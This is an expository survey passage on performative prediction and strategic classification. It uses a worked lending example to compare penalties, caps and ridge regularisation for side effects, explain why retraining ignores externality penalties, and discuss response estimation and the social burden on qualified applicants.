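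Ridge regularisation is a standard technique that adds a multiple of ||θ||² to the loss to keep the parameters small. Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli (2026), in *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning*, use it to counteract feedback during retraining, and find that with plentiful data the best weight is proportional to the strength of the feedback. In the biased-coin example, where μ and ε are both 0.2, retraining leads to θ = 0.25, and a ridge weight of 0.2 brings it back to 0.2, the correct value when nobody reacts. Cyffers and colleagues score their models on the world without reactions, D(0), partly so that a model cannot score better by pushing people towards predictable behaviour. Scoring this way removes a reward for steering, but it does not include any preference about defaults or turnout.

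### A trap with yes-or-no outcomes

Miller and colleagues propose their penalty to keep the average of z near z*. It works when z is the default rate of a large portfolio, but fails when z records whether a single borrower defaulted.

Let y be 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability of default. The expected penalty is

E(y − z*)² = p(1 − z*)² + (1 − p)z*² = z*² + (1 − 2z*)p.

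This penalty is a straight line in p, so it has no lowest point at z* or anywhere else between 0 and 1. With a target of 10%, it equals 0.01 + 0.8p. Cutting the default rate from 10% to 5% reduces the penalty by 0.04, as does cutting it from 30% to 25%, so the lender gains by cutting it to zero. With a target above 50%, the line slopes down and the penalty is lowest when everybody defaults.

The penalty creates no incentive when the target is 50%. Suppose a planner wants drivers to divide evenly between two roads, and records y = 1 for each driver who takes road A and y = 0 for each driver who takes road B. Every driver's outcome is 0.5 away from the target of 0.5, so the squared penalty is 0.25 per driver whether the roads are balanced or one is jammed.

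The cause is again the variance of the outcome, p(1 − p), whose curvature cancels that of (p − z*)². The variance would affect the accuracy term in the same way if the lender scored its forecast on single loans instead of the whole portfolio. Half the expected squared error would then be 0.05 + 0.15θ, and accuracy alone would favour a forecast of 0%.

To aim for a target rate z*, the designer has to penalise the distribution itself, with the term (E[y] − z*)². This penalty is not an average over individual records, so the result about adding f(z) does not apply to it directly. However, if the default probability is linear in θ, the penalty is the square of a linear function and therefore convex.

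In practice the lender would estimate E[y] from the default rate in a group of loans. If loans default independently and the lender penalises the squared distance between that rate and 10%, the expected penalty is lowest at a default probability of zero for groups of up to five loans, 5.6% for groups of ten and 9.6% for groups of a hundred. If defaults tend to come together, as in a recession, the default rate varies even in a very large group, so the expected penalty is still lowest at a default probability below 10%.

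### Charges and caps

A lender who does not want to set a target default rate could use a linear penalty, which adds a fixed amount to the loss for each default. Another option is to cap the default rate, which avoids having to choose a penalty weight. In the lending example, a squared penalty with λ = 3, a linear penalty of 0.075 times the default rate, and a cap of 12.5% all produce a forecast of 5%.

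They differ when conditions change. Suppose that in a bad year 15% of borrowers would default even if the lender predicted no risk, and that the settings stay the same.

| Rule | Normal year: forecast, then default rate | Bad year: forecast, then default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 20%, 20% | 30%, 30% |
| Squared penalty, target 10%, λ = 3 | 5%, 12.5% | 0%, 15% |
| Charge of 0.075 | 5%, 12.5% | 15%, 22.5% |
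| Cap of 12.5% | 5%, 12.5% | no forecast meets the cap |

With the charge, the forecast error stays at 7.5 points in both years and defaults rise. The cap limits defaults however much accuracy is lost, but in the bad year no forecast the lender can announce meets it. With the squared penalty, the error and the excess both grow, in a fixed ratio of three to one. A charge therefore makes sense if each default does about the same harm however many there are, and a squared penalty makes sense if the harm grows faster than the number of defaults. A cap makes sense if nobody is willing to exceed the limit for the sake of accuracy, provided that some forecast can meet it.

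A cap on a side effect still implies a penalty for it in the loss. The standard way to solve a constrained problem is to add each constraint to the loss, weighted by a multiplier that the algorithm adjusts until the constraint just holds. For the 12.5% cap in a normal year, the multiplier is 0.075. *Zero-Regret Performative Prediction Under Inequality Constraints* (Yan and Cao, 2023) applies this method to performative prediction. Its algorithm repeatedly adjusts θ to reduce the penalized loss, raises each multiplier when θ breaks the constraint, and lowers it when there is room to spare. In every round, it also tries a slightly altered model and compares the resulting data to estimate how strongly the population reacts.

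Yan and Cao give the example of an investor whose purchases affect the returns on the assets. The constraints limit the share of money in any one asset, the variance of the returns and the cost of selling. For location families with suitably convex losses and constraints, Yan and Cao prove that both the total shortfall against the best permitted model and the total violation of the constraints grow no faster than √T over T rounds. The bound on the average violation per round therefore shrinks roughly tenfold when there are a hundred times as many rounds. But a round below the limit can offset a round above it, which is acceptable for a budget and less so for a safety limit.

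Their constraints apply to the model's parameters, and the designer must know them beforehand. A cap on defaults instead constrains what borrowers do. To turn "at most 12.5% default" into "forecast at most 5%", the lender needs to know both the 0.1 and the 0.5 in the reaction formula, which the penalty also requires.

*Projected Gradient Descent for Constrained Decision-Dependent Optimization* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lets the constraint depend on how people respond to the decision. In its parking example, prices affect how long people park, and parking times can determine which prices are allowed. The method takes a step that lowers the loss, then moves to the nearest decision allowed under the latest data. The steps must not be too small, because if the allowed region moves further than the decision does, the correction can undo the progress. The method is limited as a way to control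 side effects because it finds stable decisions rather than optimal ones, and because the decision must appear directly in the constraint. A simple cap on the default rate does not meet this requirement, since the forecast affects that rate only through the borrowers.

### Harms that begin at a threshold

Many harms occur only when some quantity crosses a threshold. A bank fails when withdrawals exceed its reserves, and a hospital turns patients away when its beds are full. The natural penalty is zero below the threshold and a fixed amount K above it, and this step function is not convex.

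Suppose that a regulator imposes a fine of K if the portfolio's default rate exceeds 15%, and that the noise is negligible. The lender can sensibly either forecast 20%, make no error and pay the fine, or forecast 10%, keep the default rate at 15% and accept a loss of 0.00125, which is half the squared error. The second choice is better if K is above 0.00125, and no forecast in between is ever best. An algorithm that starts at 20% and tries slightly lower forecasts will not find the 10% forecast, because the fine stays the same until the default rate falls to 15%. Noise would smooth the step, but the expected fine would still barely change with the forecast when the default rate is well above 15%.

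A common remedy is to add a penalty proportional to the excess over the threshold. This function, called a hinge, is zero up to 15% and then rises in a straight line, so it is convex. If the penalty is c times the excess, the lender's best default rate is 20% minus c until c reaches 0.05, and it stays at 15% for any larger c. The lender no longer has to know the exact harm of crossing the threshold, only that it is large enough. The hinge does introduce some distortion, since the penalty at 16% is small even if the full damage has already been done.

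Rosenfeld and colleagues wanted to penalise a model for every person whose chance of ending up at least as well off as before was below some level, say 90%. Because this penalty is all or nothing, they replaced it with one that varies by degree. They estimated an interval that should contain the person's new outcome with the chosen probability, and set the penalty to the amount by which the interval's lower end fell short of the person's present outcome. For example, a patient with a health score of 60 and an interval from 55 to 80 adds 5 to the penalty. If the interval were 62 to 80, the same patient would add nothing.

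To compute this, the designer must know which features people can change and how far they will follow the model. The relation between features and outcomes must also stay the same when people change their features, which the original data cannot confirm. In a synthetic test with large steps, people moved so far from the data that the intervals became unreliable and the method failed. Rosenfeld and colleagues warn that the method could make outcomes worse if the assumptions are wrong.

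A designer can also keep the threshold and limit the probability of crossing it. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, call such limits intractable in general, because the probability depends on a distribution that the decision changes. They sample outcomes under the current decision and require that the next decision not cross the threshold in any of them. If the decision is a single number and the constraint is convex, their formula implies that 90 outcomes are enough for 99% confidence that the probability of crossing is at most 5%. That confidence applies to the conditions that produced the sample, so the designer has to draw a new sample after each change in the decision.

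### Distance from a baseline

All these methods require somebody to say which outcomes are bad. When the outcomes are people's tastes and opinions, people often can't agree on this. An alternative is to choose a baseline that seems acceptable and penalise departures from it. The 10% target in the lending example is such a baseline, since it is the default rate that would hold if the lender predicted no risk.

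*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to systems that choose what people see online. A system trained for long-term engagement can gain by changing its users' preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. The paper used two baselines: the preferences a user starts with, and those the user would develop if the recommendations were random. It measured distance by how much the user would have enjoyed the same items with the baseline preferences. The distance is large if, for example, someone has come to love videos that their earlier self would have disliked.

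Carroll and colleagues' penalised system maximises the sum of three scores, which measure the user's enjoyment according to current preferences, initial preferences and preferences under random recommendations. In a simulation, the system trained for engagement alone scored 7.49, −0.08 and −1.09, a total of 6.33. The penalised system scored 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57, a total of 16.05. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is 30%, which would matter to a company that sells advertising. The penalised system's higher total is partly expected, because it was trained on that total and the other system was not. The engagement system's second score is more informative, because it shows that users ended up with items they would have rated slightly below zero according to their initial preferences.

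The method needs no list of good and bad preferences, but it does need an estimate of how preferences would have developed without the system, which nobody can observe. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on past choices to make this estimate, assuming they knew how preferences translate into choices. The model ranked the systems correctly but overrated the harmful engagement system, giving it a total of 8.91 instead of 6.33. They also designed the simulated users so that manipulation would increase engagement, which may not be true of real users.

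A baseline also penalises changes that people would welcome. Someone who discovers chess through a recommendation has moved away from their initial preferences, just as someone drawn into conspiracy theories has. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution. They add the baseline scores to engagement instead of replacing it, because minimising only the distance from initial preferences would reward a system for keeping its users from ever changing their minds.

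## Why does ordinary retraining ignore such a penalty?

When data keep shifting, the usual way to train a model is retraining, or refitting the model to the data its last version produced. But when Miller and colleagues proposed the penalty, they observed that retraining ends at the same models with or without it.

### A constant when the data are fixed

Suppose that the model θₜ is in use and has produced data with the distribution D(θₜ). With a penalty f(z) of weight λ, retraining chooses the next model as

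θₜ₊₁ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ) + λf(z)], where z ~ D(θₜ).

Ordinary retraining uses data collected under the old model, so the average of λf(z) is the same for every candidate θ. Adding it to every candidate's loss does not change which candidate has the lowest loss. The next model is therefore the same for every λ, including zero, and so is every later model. The stable models, which retraining leaves unchanged, are also the same.

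The proof holds for f of any shape, however strongly people react. It also works for a finite sample, where the lender could calculate the average penalty before fitting a model, and for a penalty on the whole distribution, such as (E[y] − z*)². Methods that adjust the model in small steps on current data also ignore the penalty, because f(z) does not contain θ and so its gradient with respect to θ is zero.

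In the lending example, the default rate is 10% plus half the forecast, and the target is 10%. Retraining sets each forecast to the last default rate. Starting from 0%, the forecast moves to 10%, 15%, 17.5% and so on, halving its distance to 20% each time. The table shows the loss without noise, first with no penalty and then with a heavy one.

| Forecast | Default rate that follows | Loss with λ = 0 | Loss with λ = 9 |
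|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 10% | 15% | 0.0013 | 0.0125 |
| 15% | 17.5% | 0.0003 | 0.0256 |
| 17.5% | 18.75% | 0.0001 | 0.0345 |
| 20% (the limit) | 20% | 0 | 0.0450 |

With λ = 9, the best forecast is 2%, which gives a loss of 0.0045. The lender starts close to that, and retraining makes its loss nine times as large. For any λ above 1, the lender ends with a higher loss than it started with.

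A more sophisticated search for stability also ignores the penalty. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) look for stable mixtures, in which the forecaster picks a model at random from a list. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. A penalty f(z) adds the same amount to both sides of that comparison, so it cancels. Their method finds a stable mixture with few deployments, for any convex loss and any pattern of reactions, but it uses only the slope of the loss with the data held fixed, so it would return the same mixture for every λ.

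### The missing part of the gradient

The gradient of the performative risk, which collects its slopes in all the parameters, shows what retraining leaves out. Let p_θ(z) be the probability density of the record z when the model θ is in use. Miller and colleagues split the gradient into two parts:

∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p_θ(z)], where z ~ D(θ).

The first part is the effect of changing the model while the data stay fixed, and the second is the effect of the data's response. The factor ∇log p_θ(z) is positive for records that become more common as θ rises and negative for records that become rarer, so the second part is positive if raising θ makes high-loss records more common. Adding λf(z) to the loss doesn't change the first part and adds λE[f(z) ∇log p_θ(z)] to the second.

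For the lender, the first part is 0.5θ − 0.1 and the second is 0.05 − 0.25θ + 0.25λθ. Retraining stops where the first part is zero, at θ = 20%. The second part is then 0.05λ, so a lower forecast would still reduce the penalised loss, and would reduce it more when λ is larger. The best forecast is θ = 0.2/(1 + λ), the only point where the two parts add up to zero.

Leaving out the second part can do harm even without a penalty. Miller and colleagues show this with the example that marked the threshold for convexity, where z is always εθ. If γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.75, the loss is θ²/2 − θz, and each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ shrinks towards zero, the only stable point. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at zero, so each round makes the model worse and moves it closer to the worst possible model.

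The loss in that example is strange because it has no lower bound if θ can grow without limit. A second example uses squared error. The outcome has a mean of 10 whatever the forecast, but its standard deviation equals the forecast, as if larger predictions made people behave more erratically. Retraining leads to a forecast of 10, with an expected squared error of 100. A forecast of 5 has an expected squared error of only 50, even though it is 5 below the mean outcome.

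Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L limits how fast the loss can change as the data change. When reactions are weak, this bound is small and retraining may be good enough. An externality penalty weakens the guarantee because it makes the loss more sensitive to the data, so L grows with λ.

### Penalties on the parameters

Retraining does respond to a penalty that contains θ. Suppose the lender adds a ridge penalty, (r/2)θ², to half the squared error. Each new forecast is then the last default rate divided by 1 + r, and retraining converges to 0.1/(0.5 + r). With r = 0.5, the forecast is 10% and the default rate is 15%, the same as the lender would get with the externality penalty at λ = 1 if it could minimise that penalised loss properly. In this example, setting r = λ/2 gives the right forecast for every λ.

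The lender needs to know how borrowers respond to work out that rule. If each point on the forecast added 0.3 points to the default rate instead of 0.5, the right setting would be about r = 0.13λ. The ridge penalty also helps only because smaller forecasts lead to fewer defaults. If a higher forecast improved the outcome, as with the drug and its placebo effect, shrinking the forecast would make the outcome worse.

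Cyffers and colleagues still prefer this kind of penalty to estimating people's responses, because estimation needs many deployments and has so far worked mainly on small, artificial problems. They tested ridge penalties on real data about house prices and law students, with artificial reactions added. With 4,000 records per round, the best penalty grew with the strength of the reaction, as their theory predicted. With only 100 records and 22 features, the best penalty shrank as reactions grew stronger. A neural network trained on credit data, with simulated applicants who copied features from one another, also needed more regularisation as reactions grew stronger. These experiments measured prediction error or accuracy, so they give no evidence about defaults or other side effects.

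Some fairness penalties work in the same way. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) penalises the squared difference between two groups' average scores, which retraining can reduce.

### Searching with and without a model of the response

For an externality penalty to affect the choice of model, a designer has to find out how the data change with the model. The simplest way is to try slightly different models and compare the results. Suppose the lender has settled on a forecast of 20% and sets λ = 1. It forecasts 19% for some borrowers and 21% for others, and finds penalised losses of 0.0045 and 0.0055, ignoring noise. Dividing the difference in losses by the 0.02 difference in forecasts gives a slope of 0.05. Because the slope is positive, the lender lowers its forecast and repeats the test.

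With many parameters, derivative-free search shifts all of them at once in a random direction and uses the resulting loss to estimate the gradient. It requires the performative risk to be convex, but it doesn't require a theory of how people react. It is slow because it needs about d²/Δ² records to get within Δ of the lowest possible risk with d parameters. For 20 parameters and Δ = 0.01, that is about four million records, ignoring constant factors.

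Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method for location families, whose data take the form z₀ + μθ:

1. The designer deploys many randomly varied models, records the data that follow, and estimates the shift μ by least squares. The designer also deploys the model θ = 0 repeatedly to collect records z₀ that no prediction has influenced.
2. The designer then finds, on a computer, the θ with the lowest average loss on the simulated records z₀ + μ̂θ, where μ̂ is the estimate of μ.

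The penalty has an effect in the second stage because it is now f(z₀ + μ̂θ), which changes with θ instead of staying constant. A lender who sees default rates of 12.5% and 17.5% after forecasts of 5% and 15% can infer that the rate is 10% plus half the forecast, and then calculate the best forecast for any λ without another experiment.

Under suitable smoothness and convexity conditions, the two-stage method needs about d/Δ records if each record contains roughly as many numbers as the model has parameters. In the example with 20 parameters, that is 2,000 records instead of four million.

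Miller and colleagues compared the two methods with two forms of stochastic gradient descent. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts the model in small steps on current data, so it behaves like retraining. The "greedy" form redeploys the model after every step, and the "lazy" form collects a growing number of records between deployments. They ran each method 50 times on two tasks.

The first was a linear regression with 20 parameters, in which the model shifted every outcome by μᵀθ. Both forms of gradient descent came close to the optimum when the shift was weak (μ had length 0.01) but made no progress when it was strong (length 100). Under the strong shift, derivative-free search still improved, though much more slowly than under the weak one, and the two-stage method converged about as quickly as before.

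In the second task, a simulated bank predicts default from applicants' features, and applicants change some of these features to get a better score, by an amount proportional to ε. At ε = 0.0001, both the two-stage method and derivative-free search reached clearly higher accuracy than gradient descent. The two-stage method needed a few thousand records, while derivative-free search had not fully converged after a million. At ε = 100, beyond the range where theory guarantees convexity, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy. Gradient descent improved little after about 10,000 records, and derivative-free search never reached useful accuracy despite extensive tuning.

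These results are strong evidence that anticipating reactions can help, but both simulations gave the two-stage method an advantage, because people reacted in exactly the linear way it assumes. Neither simulation included an externality penalty, so they show that the method can find accurate models, but not how well it would control a default rate.

### When the response model is wrong

Real borrowers will not follow a straight line exactly. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, study what happens when a designer fits a simplified model of the response and then optimises as if it were true. They prove that the resulting performative risk exceeds the lowest possible one by at most

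2 × (misspecification error + statistical error).

The statistical error comes from having limited data. For a broad class of problems, it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records, so quadrupling the data roughly halves it. More data does not reduce the misspecification error, which is the largest gap, over all the models the designer could deploy, between the true risk and the risk predicted by the best-fitting response model.

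A wrong model can still be useful. In Lin and Zrnic's example, a coin lands heads with probability 0.5 + μθ + ηθ², where θ is the forecast, but the forecaster fits the straight line 0.5 + βθ. If μ and η are both 0.1, a large sample gives β = 0.175 and a forecast of 0.635, close to the optimal forecast of 0.634.

The alternative is to assume no particular form of response, which avoids misspecification but takes far more data. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) developed a search method that works this way. According to Lin and Zrnic, its error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d+1)), where n is the number of samples and d is the number of parameters. With five parameters, halving the error takes 64 times the data.

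Lin and Zrnic's simulations showed the same pattern. They fitted a linear response model to data that also contained a quadratic effect, and in another case assumed the wrong cost for applicants to change their features. Both times, their method's error quickly leveled off at a point that reflected how wrong the response model was. Derivative-free search kept improving, but slowly.

An externality penalty makes errors in the response model matter more. If the model's estimate of the average of f(z) is off by some amount, the error in the predicted risk includes λ times that amount. A lender who cares a great deal about defaults therefore needs a better response model than one who cares only about accuracy. The worst-case bounds can also be wide. If 5% of applicants behave arbitrarily, the response model is accurate for the rest, and the loss always lies between 0 and 1, the excess risk could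 be as high as 0.2 even with unlimited data.

Lin and Zrnic warn that a coarse response model may represent some demographic groups badly. The lender might then lower defaults on average while raising them in a group whose reactions it misjudged. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a partial safeguard, a distributionally robust method for cases where the assumed distribution map differs from the true one. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) offers another by bounding the distance between the model a designer would choose and the truly optimal one, if at least one of the two risks is strongly convex. To use such a bound, the designer must estimate how wrong the response model might be.

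### What it costs to learn the response

Experiments on borrowers also have side effects. Suppose the lender, which now forecasts a 20% default risk, instead forecasts a 10% default risk for one group of 1,000 borrowers and 30% for another group of the same size. About 150 people default in the first group and 250 in the second, compared with 200 in each without the experiment. The total is unchanged, but the experiment prevents about 50 defaults in the first group and causes about 50 in the second. The lender learns that raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the default rate by about 0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.09 if borrowers default independently.

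An experiment with forecasts that are closer together can cause more harm in total. With forecasts of 15% and 25%, the lender needs about four times as many borrowers for the same precision. The higher forecast then causes 100 extra defaults instead of 50, although each borrower in that group faces a smaller rise in interest. The two-stage method also requires deploying θ = 0 many times, which for this lender means pricing loans as if nobody would default.

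*Performative Prediction with Bandit Feedback* (2023) argues that an algorithm should be judged by how its imperfect models affect people during the search, as well as by the quality of the final model. The usual measure is total regret, which adds up how much each deployed model's loss exceeds the best model's loss. Jagadeesan and colleagues try to keep this total low by using the data from each deployment to evaluate models that have not yet been deployed. If the loss includes a penalty for defaults, the total also counts the extra defaults that the search causes, though it does not show who bears them.

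Deployments can be scarce even when data are plentiful. Farina and Perdomo give the example of a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of records a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. They consider the tools for finding stable models relatively mature, whereas every known method for finding optimal ones relies on significant simplifying assumptions about how people react. However, the tools for finding stable models cannot respond to an externality penalty.

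Changing people's outcomes can also make it harder to learn from their data. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much worse a model can do on new people than on its training sample when that sample has reacted to earlier predictions. The bound grows with the share of the sample that reacted. In the worst case, people in the sample make the predictions come true, while everyone else makes them false.

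They illustrate this with German records on 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. The model predicts who will stay unemployed, so that job centres can offer training to those at high risk. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 people, or 3%. Treating these changes as reactions to predictions gives a bound of about 0.3 on the gap in logistic loss, of which 0.29 comes from the reactions and 0.01 from the limited sample. This is a wide margin, because a model that gave everybody a 50% chance would have a loss of only 0.69. The records contain no actual predictions, so the bound does not measure a real system's error.

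Rodemann and colleagues conclude that the first model, fitted before anybody reacted, has the best performance guarantee on new people. Later samples still help estimate what share of the population will react. To use an externality penalty, the designer also has to know in which direction people move.

Lenders also see repayment only for the applicants they accept. Valdrighi and colleagues show that this can badly mislead retraining, even when predictions do not affect anyone's behaviour. In their example, every applicant would repay. Nine in ten have the feature x = −1 and the rest have x = 1. The model gives each applicant the score θx, with θ ≥ 0, and the lender accepts scores of zero or more. With everyone's repayment data, the best choice is θ = 0, which accepts everybody. But a lender who starts with any positive θ sees only the applicants with x = 1, all of whom repay. Retraining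 on them pushes θ as high as it can go, so the lender keeps rejecting the 90% of applicants with x = −1.

Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy is to assume nearly the worst about each rejected applicant, within limits set by how similar accepted applicants repaid. In a lending simulation with 400 rounds of retraining, this method stayed closer than the others they tested to the model that full repayment data would have produced. An externality penalty on defaults could affect the method by changing which unseen outcome counts as the worst. That effect does not depend on how borrowers respond to the model, so it would not steer the lender to the best forecast.

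To set the limits, the lender must know how quickly the chance of repayment can change between similar applicants. Data on accepted applicants alone are not enough to estimate this. In one test, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated it by accepting a small number of applicants at random. A real lender that did the same would find some good borrowers it had been rejecting, but would also lend to some people who then defaulted.

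## Whose costs should the loss count, and how can they be measured?

A lender that adds defaults to its loss function still ignores what applicants spend to get a loan. Some people open extra credit lines because they expect this to improve a model's prediction about them, and neither the prediction error nor the default rate measures that effort. Research on strategic classification studies this behaviour. In the standard version, an institution publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, who can then change their features at a cost. These changes don't affect whether they are qualified, so an applicant who opens a credit line to look safer is no more likely to repay.

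The usual model gives acceptance a value of 1 and measures costs on the same scale. If a person changes their features from x to x′, their utility is

u = h(x′) − c(x, x′),

where h(x′) is 1 if the rule accepts x′ and 0 if not, and c(x, x′) is the cost of the change. People choose the x′ with the highest utility, so they change only if this gets them accepted and costs no more than acceptance is worth.

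An institution that ignores this behaviour can lose a lot of accuracy. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, simulated it with data on 7,076 users of a social network, half of them spammers. A standard classifier labelled about 81% of the users correctly when nobody reacted, but only about 54% when they did. A classifier trained to anticipate the reaction labelled about 80% correctly. Institutions often recover accuracy like this by making the rule stricter, so qualified people have to do more to satisfy it.

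### The burden on qualified people

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, introduced a measure of this cost. A person's individual burden is the cost of the cheapest change that would get them accepted, or zero if the rule accepts them already. The social burden is the average over qualified people (y = 1):

B(h) = E[min c(x, x′) | y = 1], where the minimum is over all x′ with h(x′) = 1.

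Suppose a lender scores applicants by their true chance of repaying, x, which is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Raising the score by 0.2 costs an applicant as much as a loan is worth, so c(x, x′) = 5(x′ − x) for any increase. If the lender sets a threshold τ, applicants with true scores between τ − 0.2 and τ pay to reach it, so everyone with a true score of at least τ − 0.2 gets a loan. With a = τ − 0.2, the lender's accuracy is ½ + a − a², and the social burden is 5τ³/3.

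| Threshold | Lowest true score that gets a loan | Accuracy | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 71% | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 74% | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 75% | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 74% | 0.85 |

If nobody could change their score, the best threshold would be 0.5, with 75% accuracy. When applicants can change their scores, the lender has to raise the threshold to 0.7 to get the same result. An applicant with a true score of 0.55 gets a loan either way, but at the higher threshold they must first raise their score, which uses up three quarters of the loan's value.

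Milli and colleagues prove that this pattern is general if costs are "outcome monotonic", meaning that people can lower their apparent chance of being qualified at no cost, and that raising it costs more the further they go. The cost then depends only on that chance, so every classifier, however many features it uses, has the same accuracy and burden as some threshold on that chance. Raising the threshold never lowers the burden, because it cannot reduce anyone's cost of being accepted. A threshold below 0.5 is never more accurate than one at 0.5, so the lender can improve on the accuracy it gets at 0.5 only by raising the threshold, and any such improvement strictly increases the burden.

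This leaves a range of defensible thresholds, here from 0.5 to 0.7. Above 0.7, accuracy and burden both get worse. Retraining does not settle the choice, because every threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 is performatively stable. The applicants who take on the burden of reaching such a threshold repay at least half the time, so the lender has no reason to reject them. Milli and colleagues find that stable thresholds generally form a range ending at the most accurate one, and they see the lower burden of the other thresholds as a reason to consider them. They suggest, for example, that a university might drop a test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars if it barely improves admissions.

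### Unequal costs

The same rule can burden one group much more than another. Suppose qualified members of both groups have the same features, but every change costs group b κ times as much as group a. The gap in social burden is then (κ − 1) times group a's burden, so the gap grows with the threshold. If changes cost group b 50% more in the lending example, the gap is 0.10 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.29 at 0.7. Under mild conditions on the cost function, the gap also grows with the threshold when both groups face the same costs but qualified members of group b tend to have lower scores.

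Milli and colleagues found such a difference in a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to 0–100. Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Assuming a fixed cost per point, they calculated that the gap in burden widens as the threshold rises, and widens faster if each point costs Black applicants more. The scores and repayments are real data, but the cost per point is assumed, so the study is better evidence of which group bears the larger burden than of how large either group's burden is.

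If we compare the expected utility of qualified people instead of their burden, group b still does no better than group a, but the gap need not grow with the threshold, because a very strict rule can make both groups give up, leaving both with zero utility.

Unequal costs also affect who gets accepted. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, study an institution that must apply one rule to everybody. Suppose that people with a true score of at least 0.5 are qualified, and that members of group A can raise their scores by up to 0.3, while members of group B, who face higher costs, can raise theirs by up to 0.1. A threshold of 0.8 would classify group A perfectly, and 0.6 would classify group B perfectly. At 0.7, the institution accepts unqualified members of A with true scores from 0.4 to 0.5 and rejects qualified members of B with true scores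 from 0.5 to 0.6. Hu and colleagues prove that every rule worth considering makes only these two kinds of error. Their proof covers rules that use many features if costs are linear.

Paying part of group B's costs can leave some of its members worse off. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the institution uses a threshold of 0.398 without a subsidy and accepts every qualified member of B. If it may subsidise, its best policy is to cover 44% of B's costs and raise the threshold to 0.546, at which it rejects some qualified members of B. By the example's cost formula, a member of B with a score of 0.35 pays 0.47 without the subsidy and 0.99 with it. The institution is better off, but nobody in either group is. Hu and colleagues prove only that this can happen, and an institution can avoid it by continuing to accept the same people when it introduces the subsidy.

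An institution might instead try to accept the same share of qualified people in each group. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) points out that this does not guarantee a small gap in burden. Suppose a lender rejects 20% of the qualified members of each group. If the rejected members are two points short of the cutoff in one group and twenty points short in the other, the second group's burden is ten times as large, assuming the same cost per point.

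### Adding people's costs to the loss

Levanon and Rosenfeld include people's interests in training by minimising

Σ L(Δ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λR.

Here Δ(xᵢ) stands for the features that person i would choose in response to the model, L is the prediction loss on those features, and R is a social term with weight λ. The model gives each person a score s(x) and accepts them if s(x) ≥ 0. Levanon and Rosenfeld propose three versions of R:

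- **Expected utility:** R = −Σ [h(Δ(xᵢ)) − c(xᵢ, Δ(xᵢ))], where h is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. This term rewards cheap acceptance for everybody, qualified or not.
- **Social burden:** R = Σ min c(xᵢ, x′), where the sum is over qualified people and the minimum is over all x′ with s(x′) ≥ 0.
- **Recourse:** R = Σ σ(−s(xᵢ)) · σ(−s(Δ(xᵢ))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A rejected person has recourse if they can win approval at a cost worth paying. Someone with a score of −2 adds 0.78 to this term if they cannot improve, and 0.44 if they can just reach the boundary.

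The designer calculates each person's response to the model from an assumed cost function, so these terms change as the model trains, unlike a penalty on data already collected. Levanon and Rosenfeld smooth the jump between rejection and acceptance so that they can differentiate the response and train with gradient descent.

The same rule can score well on one of the three terms and badly on another. An applicant who must spend 98% of a loan's value to get it has recourse, but gains almost nothing and bears a heavy burden. The utility term counts a loan to someone who will default as a benefit, so it works against a penalty on defaults. Milli and colleagues leave unqualified people out of their measure partly because a loan they cannot repay may harm them. All three terms are at or near their best values if the lender accepts everybody, so they make sense only alongside a measure of accuracy.

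Levanon and Rosenfeld tested the terms on 3,000 records of credit card customers, half of whom had defaulted, with 11 features such as age, bill amounts and payment history. They simulated the customers' reactions and trained models with different values of λ. For all three terms, a small λ brought a large improvement with little or no loss of accuracy, and further improvements reduced accuracy progressively more.

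The lending example suggests why the first reductions in burden sacrifice little accuracy. Accuracy hardly changes near its peak, so lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.68 reduces accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points but reduces the burden by 8%. Sometimes the burden can fall with no loss of accuracy. If all qualified applicants have a score of 70, all unqualified ones have 40, and nobody finds it worthwhile to gain more than 20 points, every threshold from 61 to 90 separates the two groups perfectly. At 70 or below, qualified applicants bear no burden, while at 90 their burden equals the loan's full value to them. The lender's interests therefore conflict with those of qualified applicants only when easing the burden on qualified applicants also lets unqualified ones in.

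The designer may also be able to reduce the effort required of reliable borrowers by choosing different features. A model that relies on a long payment history, which these borrowers already have, may be as accurate as one that relies on the number of open accounts, and require less effort from them. Milli and colleagues' theorem does not cover this possibility, because it assumes that cost depends only on a person's apparent chance of being qualified.

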